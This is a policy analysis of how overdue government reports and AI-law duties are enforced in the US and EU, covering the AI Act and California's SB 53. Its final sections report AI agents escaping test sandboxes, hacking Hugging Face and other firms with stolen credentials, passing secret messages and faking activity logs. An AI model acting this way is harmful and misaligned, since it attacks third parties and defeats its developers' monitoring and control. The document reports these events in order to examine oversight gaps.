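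Judges can refuse the exception when other considerations outweigh the public's interest in enforcement. An agency might argue, as federal agencies do, that a report meant only for legislators is a matter for the legislature. The argument seems weaker in California because the state's courts aren't bound by the federal rules on standing, but it could succeed. The same question would arise if the state's emergency services office missed the report on AI safety incidents that is due in January 2027.

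The writ evidently hasn't made California's agencies file their reports on time. Ho and colleagues estimated that the agencies may never have filed about 30 percent of their recurring reports. A likely reason is that few people both know a report is missing and care enough to hire a lawyer.

### Infringement cases in the European Union

If the safety agency belongs to an EU country and an EU directive requires the report, the union can complain to the European Commission. The Commission can then bring an infringement case against the country, because EU law holds the state responsible for its agencies. Another member state could also bring the case, but states rarely sue each other.

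The Commission first sends the government a formal letter and usually gives it two months to reply. If the Commission isn't satisfied, it sends a "reasoned opinion" with a final deadline. It can go to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg only after that. The Commission decides whether to take each step, and the union can't compel it to continue. An American agency has much the same freedom not to enforce under *Chaney*.

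The Commission says that states settle more than 90 percent of these cases before they reach the Court. In the rest, the letters often take a year or more, and the judges take nearly two years after that. If the agency missed its report in March 2027 and the union complained that autumn, a judgment in 2030 or 2031 would be normal. By then the agency could owe several more reports. Unlike in an American court, however, it couldn't end the case by publishing at the last minute, because the Court considers whether the state was in breach when the deadline in the reasoned opinion expired.

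The first judgment usually only declares that the state broke the law. If the state still doesn't comply, the Commission can go back to the Court and ask for a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. It can ask for these in the first case if the state hasn't told it how it has put a directive into national law. In July 2008 the Court ruled that Ireland should have had the environmental effects of a wind farm at Derrybrien properly assessed. Ireland still hadn't arranged this in November 2019, when the Court ordered it to pay €5 million plus €15,000 for each day of further delay. Governments take penalties of that size seriously, but this one came eleven years after the first judgment.

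If the neglectful body is part of the EU, the procedure is an action for failure to act. The applicant must first call on the body to act and wait two months for a response. Member states and EU institutions can then sue without showing any injury. A private applicant generally has to show that the body should have adopted a measure that was addressed to the applicant or affected it individually. A report to the general public meets neither condition, so a trade union suing over one would almost certainly fail.

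Sweden used this procedure against the Commission, which had missed a December 2013 deadline for defining which chemicals disrupt hormones. Sweden sued in July 2014 and won in December 2015. The Court can't fine an EU institution in such a case, and the Commission didn't adopt its definition for biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, until September 2017.

For a missing report, the court routes compare roughly as follows:

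| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal court, report owed only to Congress | Almost nobody outside Congress | A legal consequence of the report, or a right to take part in preparing it | Very poor |
| US federal court, law orders publication | Someone the missing information has harmed | A discrete, required act and a concrete injury | Uncertain, perhaps 1–2 years |
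| Clean Air Act and similar laws | Anyone with standing, after giving notice | A missed duty that is not discretionary | Good, but only under laws with such a clause |
| California writ of mandate | Usually any interested citizen | A clear, ministerial duty | Fairly good |
| EU infringement | The Commission or a member state | A breach of EU law by a state | Good but slow, with fines usually only after a second judgment |
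| EU failure to act | Member states and EU institutions, rarely others | An EU body's failure to act after a formal request | Good for a state, very poor for a union |

### Pressure without a court

Most people who want an overdue report will never sue, but legislators have other ways to get one, such as asking an auditor to examine the agency. GAO says that agencies carry out around 70 to 75 percent of its recommendations within four years, though they were much slower to act on its 2023 report on AI. Agencies can choose not to comply, and some of the changes might have happened without the audit. For example, the New York commission caught up after the Comptroller criticised it, but it might have done so anyway.

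Audits can also support a lawsuit. GAO reported in April 2005 that the climate assessment was overdue, and officials still hadn't produced it more than two years later. But when environmental groups sued, Judge Armstrong cited GAO's report as evidence that officials had missed the deadline, so the groups had less to prove.

Legislators have more leverage when an agency wants something from them. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2017 law that barred the State Department from committing certain funds for Central America until it had sent Congress a plan for spending them. Another law lets the Navy Secretary waive a limit on how long ships stay deployed overseas, but only if he notifies Congress in writing and explains why. An official who doesn't send the required plan or notice can't lawfully spend the money or use the waiver, so nobody has to sue or establish standing.

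There is no good count of how often such funding conditions work, but they probably work well when an agency needs the money soon. However, the public may suffer for the agency's failure. If Congress froze the safety agency's inspection budget until the accident report appeared, warehouse workers could lose inspections and still not get the accident figures. Freezing part of the director's travel budget would do less harm and might well be enough.

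Publicity costs much less, and it may be why several agencies posted overdue AI inventories after Stanford researchers listed them. The union could tell a newspaper that the accident report is six months late. This would work only if outsiders can tell that the report is missing, and it would work best on an agency whose leaders worry about their reputation.

A committee can also call the agency's head to a hearing to explain the failure in public. But a legislature has time for very few hearings, and the official may just say that the agency is doing its best. New York's consumer department, for example, became much more active only after a new mayor replaced the commissioner who had explained its limits to the City Council.

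Repeal dates also help. Because any duty may outlive its purpose, California now requires most bills that create a report to the legislature to end the duty after about four years. Legislators who still want the report must renew the duty, which gives them a reason to ask whether the agency ever sent one. This also carries a risk for the union, because if no legislator wants the accident report enough to renew the duty to publish it, that duty will expire.

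## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The law puts duties on both public bodies and companies, so their performance can be compared. Each of the 27 member states had to name authorities to supervise AI by 2 August 2025. The European Commission had to issue guidance and supervise the developers of the most capable models. Those developers had to document their models, test them and report serious incidents. Most states missed their deadline, and the Commission missed some of its own. The companies' record is harder to judge because they submit much of the required information to the Commission privately.

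### Who owes what

The Act distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models. A system may be a finished product, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build products on it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 as examples. National authorities supervise most systems. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through a department called the AI Office.

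The main duties and their original dates are:

| Who | What the Act requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | List the bodies that protect fundamental rights | 2 November 2024 |
| Member states | Name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission | Have a code of practice for general-purpose models ready | 2 May 2025 |
| Commission | Publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 |
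| Developers of general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | From 2 August 2025 |
| Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | From 2 August 2025 |

A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are already on sale, and can demand documents and impose fines. A notifying authority approves the organisations that assess some high-risk systems before sale. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring and policing. A model has systemic risk if it reaches a certain level of capability or the Commission designates it. The risk is systemic because a failure could harm, for example, public security across the Union.

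The AI Office has few duties of its own that outsiders could see it miss. The Commission may demand information from a developer, evaluate its model, order changes and impose fines, but the Act does not oblige it to use these powers and sets no yearly number of evaluations. Nobody can therefore count missed evaluations the way the Comptroller counted what New York's equal employment commission had skipped.

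National authorities must report to the Commission every year, so a state that names no authority has nobody to write that report.

### States that named no authority

In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 states, according to Marcelin. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* shows that the list still had eight entries in April and marked three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision.

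The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, tracks which authorities member states have designated. On 17 June 2026 it found that nine states had designated both kinds of authority. Another 12 had made only partial progress, such as drafting a law or appointing one authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

Only five countries appear both on the Commission's list and among the institute's nine, although the two counts are similar: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta had designated both authorities but were missing from the list, even though Denmark's law had taken effect on the day of the deadline. Latvia was on the list, but the institute knew only of a ministry report suggesting which bodies to choose. The Commission's list is therefore a poor measure of how many states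 complied. Still, only 12 states appear in either count, so fewer than half of the EU's members had made much progress by either count.

The same states did much better at listing the bodies that protect fundamental rights. By June 2026 all 27 had named them, from one body in Hungary to 20 in Germany. This is probably largely because the duty costs little. A government can name its ombudsman or its data protection authority, which already has staff and a budget. A market surveillance authority needs new powers, and the Act requires it to have adequate money, staff and technical equipment.

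Passing a national law also takes time. Germany's cabinet adopted its bill only in February 2026, six months after the deadline, and the lower house of Poland's parliament passed one in June. But Denmark legislated on time, and member states had a year's notice of the deadline. A complicated arrangement doesn't have to take longer either. Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities in 2025, while in April 2026 the Netherlands was still proposing to divide the work among ten.

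The gap has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when enforcement of the Act's bans on certain AI practices began. The banned systems include some that manipulate people or unfairly score them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office enforces these bans when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. National authorities handle most of the rest. If a Belgian company sold landlords a banned scoring system built on someone else's model, a rejected tenant could complain to Belgium's market surveillance authority, but only if Belgium had one by then.

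The Commission can bring an infringement case against a state that names no authority, but such cases usually take years. In September 2025 a coalition of 31 civil society organisations complained in EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025) that almost no state had met its obligations, and asked the Commission to press the states harder. In April 2026 the Commission still said only, on its web page, that it "may launch" such a case. This is weak evidence that it had not launched one, because parts of the page were out of date. For example, a line saying that the list of contact points would be published "in due time" appeared directly above the list.

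### The Commission's missed dates

The Commission was in a weak position to criticise the states, because the code of practice for general-purpose models was due on 2 May 2025 and didn't appear until 10 July. Developers had little more than three weeks to study it before their duties began. The delay wasn't entirely the Commission's fault, since independent experts wrote the code after consulting many interested parties.

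The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines explaining, with examples, which systems count as high-risk. A company that sells software for screening tenants might need these guidelines to know whether it has to comply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so every month of delay left companies less time to prepare.

By then the Commission had already proposed to postpone those rules. In November 2025 it put forward a set of amendments, now known as the AI Omnibus. As Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains, the amendments moved the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Under the original proposal, the length of the delay would have depended on when technical standards and assessment bodies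 were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

There is a reasonable case for the postponement. A company can't have its system assessed if no assessor exists, and a state without a notifying authority can't approve any assessors, so the states' lateness probably added to the need for the delay. The Commission also followed the proper process by asking the Union's legislators to change the dates. OMB, by contrast, changed the timing of its own yearly review without waiting for Congress.

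The drawback is that public bodies missed their deadlines and the law then changed so that their lateness mattered less. People whom a high-risk system treats badly must wait at least 16 months longer for the Act's protection. The postponement also weakens any case for prosecuting a late state quickly, since much of its authority's work has moved to the end of 2027. The civil society groups had warned about this in their 2025 letter, when the amendments were only planned.

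The amendments also added duties, including a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. They made the AI Office responsible for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for systems built into the largest platforms. This reduces the harm done by missing national authorities but gives the AI Office more work.

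### How the Digital Services Act compares

Member states had also been late under an earlier technology law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms. Each state had to name a Digital Services Coordinator by 17 February 2024, and many missed the deadline. The Commission opened its first infringement cases within about ten weeks of that date. In May 2025 it decided to take Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to the Court of Justice for failing to name a coordinator or give it the necessary powers.

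Four of those five had also made only partial progress under the AI Act by June 2026. The fifth, Cyprus, had designated both of its AI authorities. Two-thirds of all member states were behind, so the overlap is weak evidence that some governments are habitually late.

Companies have done better than the states under the Digital Services Act, at least in form. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union must pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, and must publish the report. The first reports appeared in late 2024. The Commission designates these platforms by name, so it knows which companies owe an audit, and it can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. By contrast, a state that fails to name a coordinator usually faces a fine only after a second court judgment.

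An audit isn't necessarily rigorous, because each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, as employers do under New York's law on hiring software. But a missing audit is easy to notice. The AI Act requires model developers to evaluate their own models rather than undergo a similar yearly audit, and the code of practice sets out when they should bring in outside evaluators.

### What developers have signed and published

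The code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company one way to show that it meets its legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2025 Meta said it would not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still do everything the Act requires and show compliance some other way.

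The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the code and are following it. It also says that in the year before the AI Office gained enforcement powers, the office received information from these developers and discussed their practices with them. The Commission doesn't say which developers filed what, so outsiders can't check whether a company notified it of a new model or sent a complete risk assessment.

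The training-data summary is different because companies have to publish it. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, more than 30 companies had neither published one by late August 2026 nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. This is the best available evidence that companies neglect their duties under the Act. Only developers of models with systemic risk have to notify the Commission, so there is no complete list of the companies that owe a summary from which to calculate a compliance rate.

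Some of the 30 may also not have broken the law yet, because the Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. A company that has published nothing still has time if it released its only model in 2024, but it is already late if it released one in 2026.

### The first requests for information

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended heavily on developers' goodwill. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model designed for cybersecurity. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although Britain has no comparable law.

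The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and the AI Office used them within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, while the article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers, and 29 August was a Saturday. The requests may also have gone out on more than one day.

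According to the article on Mondaq, some of the requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor a model after release. The others went to the companies without training summaries, which had to provide the summaries and explain how they follow copyright law.

Published accounts disagree about the numbers. The law firm counts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, gives over 30 requests in total. Both could be right if only a few developers received the questions about safety. Arab48 instead says that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, sent replies about safety and security, which is harder to reconcile with the law firm's account.

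### Whether a company has to answer

Mätzler reports that each request was titled "Simple request for information", which raises the question of whether a company could lawfully ignore it. In some areas of EU law, a company may decline a simple request from the Commission but must answer if the Commission orders it to by formal decision. The article on Mondaq explains that this distinction now applies to the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A company that chooses to answer a simple request about such a system can be fined if its answer is false.

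The rule for general-purpose models is stricter. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request information from a model's developer, who "shall supply the information requested", with no exception for simple requests. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply, or that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could exceed a small developer's annual turnover.

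So the August requests required an answer if they relied on Article 91, whatever their title. They almost certainly did, since they went to developers of general-purpose models and asked about the duties that Article 91 covers. The recipients would know, because each request must state its legal basis.

An official would still have to decide to fine a company that stays silent, as with British confirmation statements.

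### Incidents that the Commission learned of from the press

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, had broken out of cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model guessed login details and entered three companies' systems.

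On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about at least some of this before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission could not yet have fined either company for staying silent, so they had some other reason to report. They may have wanted a good relationship with an overseer that was about to gain powers over them, or they may have owed similar reports to American states anyway.

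The reports turned out to be incomplete, and on Friday 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. A few days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that this was because, although the companies had reported incidents, the Commission had no overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

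Her remark doesn't establish that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law. She was speaking about AI companies generally and said that others had also had incidents. The Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, a disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, so a developer might honestly conclude that a harmless escape doesn't count. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, some incidents may go unreported because companies haven't noticed them. A larger fine for late reports would do little about that unless it also led companies to monitor their agents better.

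In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the Union, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Sources differ on when the Commission first asked about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) as reporting that the requests known by mid-October concerned the incidents. It adds that the AI Office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also dates the questions to October. But when Virkkunen described the earlier requests in October, she listed general topics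 such as security and outside evaluation, and in November she called the specific questions about incidents a new step. Her account is better evidence because she is in charge of the work and spoke within days of the second request.

Both companies had replied by early December. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* gives 24 November as the date, but no other source confirms it. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

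### Models that are still being tested

Any formal case would face a legal difficulty because the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The agents that escaped were taking part in tests. If an unreleased model escaped during a company's test and damaged a French hospital's records, the Act, on a strict reading, wouldn't apply.

The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. One of its officials, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, the Act would cover the hospital. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, disagree and see a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected.

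Another argument relies less on where the model was. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing them, as well as from selling them. People familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems stronger because it follows from a duty in the Act's text. But a company could reply that the duty begins only when a model is on the market, and no court has ruled on the question.

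If a court rejects the Commission's reading, the developers may have had no duty under the Act to report these incidents, and the complaint about learning of them from newspapers would be much weaker.

### Prompt use of powers, or questions without findings

The AI Office employs around 125 people, according to AFP. Only some of them supervise models, because the office also provides guidance and supports innovation. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Benifei also wants the office to have more technical staff and more independence. The office is part of the Commission, which negotiates with Washington over trade and technology, whereas the Act requires national authorities to act independently.

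The Commission can fairly say it moved quickly. It sent formal requests about three weeks after gaining the power to do so, opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and followed up on incomplete answers about incidents. It also searched for companies that had published no training summary, whereas New York's consumer department mostly waited for complaints about hiring software.

Critics reply that asking questions isn't the same as enforcing the law. Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office had announced no breaches or fines. A Commission spokesman told AFP that developers had already handed over information because of the Act, but he declined to give details, so outsiders can't judge whether the answers were adequate. An EU official, speaking anonymously, admitted that the Union might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends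 on their technology. If so, hiring more staff would only partly improve enforcement.

Four months is too short to decide between these views. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal case, against the social network X, in December 2023, less than four months after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms. It imposed its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic by January 2027, it will have acted almost as fast as it did under that law, and a decision in late 2028 would be normal.

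Speed will matter less if the AI Office cannot check what developers report. In November several campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders pointing out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Their letter, which Uuk summarises, asked the Union to build the capacity to check claims such as how much computing power a company used or how its model performed in safety tests. The Commission already has the legal power to evaluate a model itself, but to use it routinely, it would need people who can run such tests and dependable access to the models. It took months to get access to Mythos.

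## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

The European Commission can demand information from any company that develops a general-purpose AI model. California, where several of these companies are headquartered, relies more on what they send it. Its *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires developers to publish some documents and send others to the state, and requires state agencies to review and summarise some of what they receive. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

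### What developers owe

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review yearly, publish major changes within 30 days | The public |
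| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All, with risk assessments from large developers | By the day of release | The public |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | Within 15 days of discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Send summaries of any assessment of the risks from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The Office of Emergency Services |

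If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The framework must explain how the company deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

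SB 53 lets each company decide how strict its framework is. The attorney general enforces penalties of up to $1 million per violation against large developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of at least 3 percent of turnover. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but O'Melveny mentions the penalty only for large ones.

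The bill was originally stricter. According to a California Assembly analysis (2025), legislators tried to satisfy opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowing some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Another California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version in which incident reports went to the attorney general, who can take a developer to court.

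### What the state owes

SB 53 gives three state bodies duties of their own:

| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a channel for incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | No date | Anyone can use it, but developers' reports are confidential |
| Set up a channel for summaries of internal risks | Office of Emergency Services | No date | Confidential |
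| Review developers' incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | No date | Confidential |
| Summarise the incidents it has reviewed | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Legislature and governor |
| Summarise whistleblowers' reports | Attorney general | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Legislature and governor |
| Recommend whether to update the law's definitions | Department of Technology | Yearly, first by 1 January 2027 | Legislature |

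The law provides no money for these duties, although the agencies may have received some through the ordinary budget. It also sets no penalty for neglecting them. Someone could seek a writ of mandate over a missing yearly report. The duty to review incident reports would be harder to enforce because it has no deadline, so the office could leave a report unread for months without clearly breaking the law.

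Under SB 53, a state agency must report on plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, only if a later law provides the money. SB 53's safety duties have no such condition, so a lack of funds doesn't excuse an agency from performing them.

The first incident summary is easy to track because the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports, gives its due date as 1 January 2027. The entry lists further due dates through 2038 and no end date, although California usually ends such duties after about four years. The statute's wording, "Beginning January 1, 2027", is less exact, and an agency running late might read it as any time that year.

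Even a summary delivered on time could be nearly useless. According to the section's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the office must anonymise and combine the incidents, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. An office that had reviewed only two incidents couldn't describe them in much detail without revealing which developers were involved, and if it had reviewed none, it could satisfy the law with a single sentence that didn't explain to legislators why developers had reported nothing.

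The office may, but need not, also pass individual incident reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government. The statute doesn't address passing on the summaries of internal risks, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. Those summaries may be the most useful documents the state receives, because companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

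### The first year in California

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has set up a portal that accepts incident reports from developers and the public, and summaries of internal risks from large developers. Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the portal but doesn't name the companies that have used it. Anyone can check whether a framework or transparency report is missing from a developer's website, but only the office can tell whether the developer has sent its confidential summaries.

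Legislators can't easily tell whether companies are complying either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly privacy committee, which examined the bill before it passed. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, she said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She didn't accuse any company of a particular breach. But on a three-month schedule, the first summaries of internal risks would have been due by the spring, so the state should have had some evidence by the time of the hearing.

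In the best-known alleged violation, critics including the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own public framework. *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), a post on the blog Intelligibberish, connects the claim to the risk rating that OpenAI had given the model. It quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, as saying that OpenAI seemed to be blaming ambiguous criteria instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan.

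This remains an allegation, but it exposes a weakness in the law. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover ten topics, but it still gives companies a reason to write them vaguely, because a company can more easily argue that it complied with a vague framework than with a precise one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models got out through the sandbox's only outside connection, a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging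 Face might have the answers to their test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials and other methods.

OpenAI's models carried out about 17,600 actions in an attack between 9 and 13 July, according to the California Assembly hearing paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

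An AI system had escaped its developer's control and attacked another company, which is close to what the lawmakers behind SB 53 had worried about. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency services office, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

### Why the law may not have required a report

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

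- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

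The first three don't apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The hearing paper's summary of the law mentions only incidents that cause death, injury or damage on that scale, and leaves out deception.

Deception is the only category that could cover the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the facts then known with each part of the definition and concludes that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report the attack.

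They were unsure whether the models had deceived anyone, because nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Better evidence came in late August, when Mission Local, citing a report by the research nonprofit METR, wrote that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring.

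The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena are probably right that the exclusion doesn't apply. KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The remaining condition is that the attack showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which they consider the hardest to meet. They point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a disaster slightly more likely, and that this attack did limited damage. The case for reporting is that the condition depends on risk rather than harm. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control, and this incident involved both. Models that break into a company on their own initiative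 might one day break into a hospital network or a power grid.

The office's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the wording doesn't require it. Snow also testified about two weeks before METR's report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but few such incidents involve AI agents attacking another company without instructions.

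The start of the 15-day limit is also open to dispute. If the attack was reportable, the deadline was no later than 5 August, 15 days after OpenAI's announcement. On 10 August, John Lindsay of OpenAI told legislators that he couldn't yet classify the incident categorically under the law because the investigation was unfinished. The limit runs from the discovery of a "critical safety incident", so a company could argue that it hasn't discovered one until it has finished deciding what happened. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law should produce the information needed to judge an incident, rather than require a company to have it already.

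A company that doesn't look for incidents will have few to report. Kyla Guru of Anthropic testified that the company found its own three break-ins only when OpenAI's disclosure led it to review about 141,000 test logs. She also said one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If it was below SB 53's computing threshold, the law would have encouraged but not required Anthropic to report that model's case, whatever harm it did.

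The state might not have learned much from a report anyway, because the form has to ask only for the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that state laws don't specify what investigation should follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep.

The public learned most of the details because the companies chose to disclose them. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. According to Mission Local, the two groups could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

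California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation of the attack. In August, 15 other state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex (2026). They wrote that the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, among others. These general laws don't depend on whether the attack was a critical safety incident, so they may be more useful against OpenAI than the law written for frontier AI.

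### Auditors, an order and recommendations

On 24 August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would help with incidents that a company hasn't noticed, but it might not cover a model that escapes its sandbox without affecting other organisations.

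In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Both laws mainly concern who does the auditing, and SB 53 still doesn't require a developer to hire an auditor.

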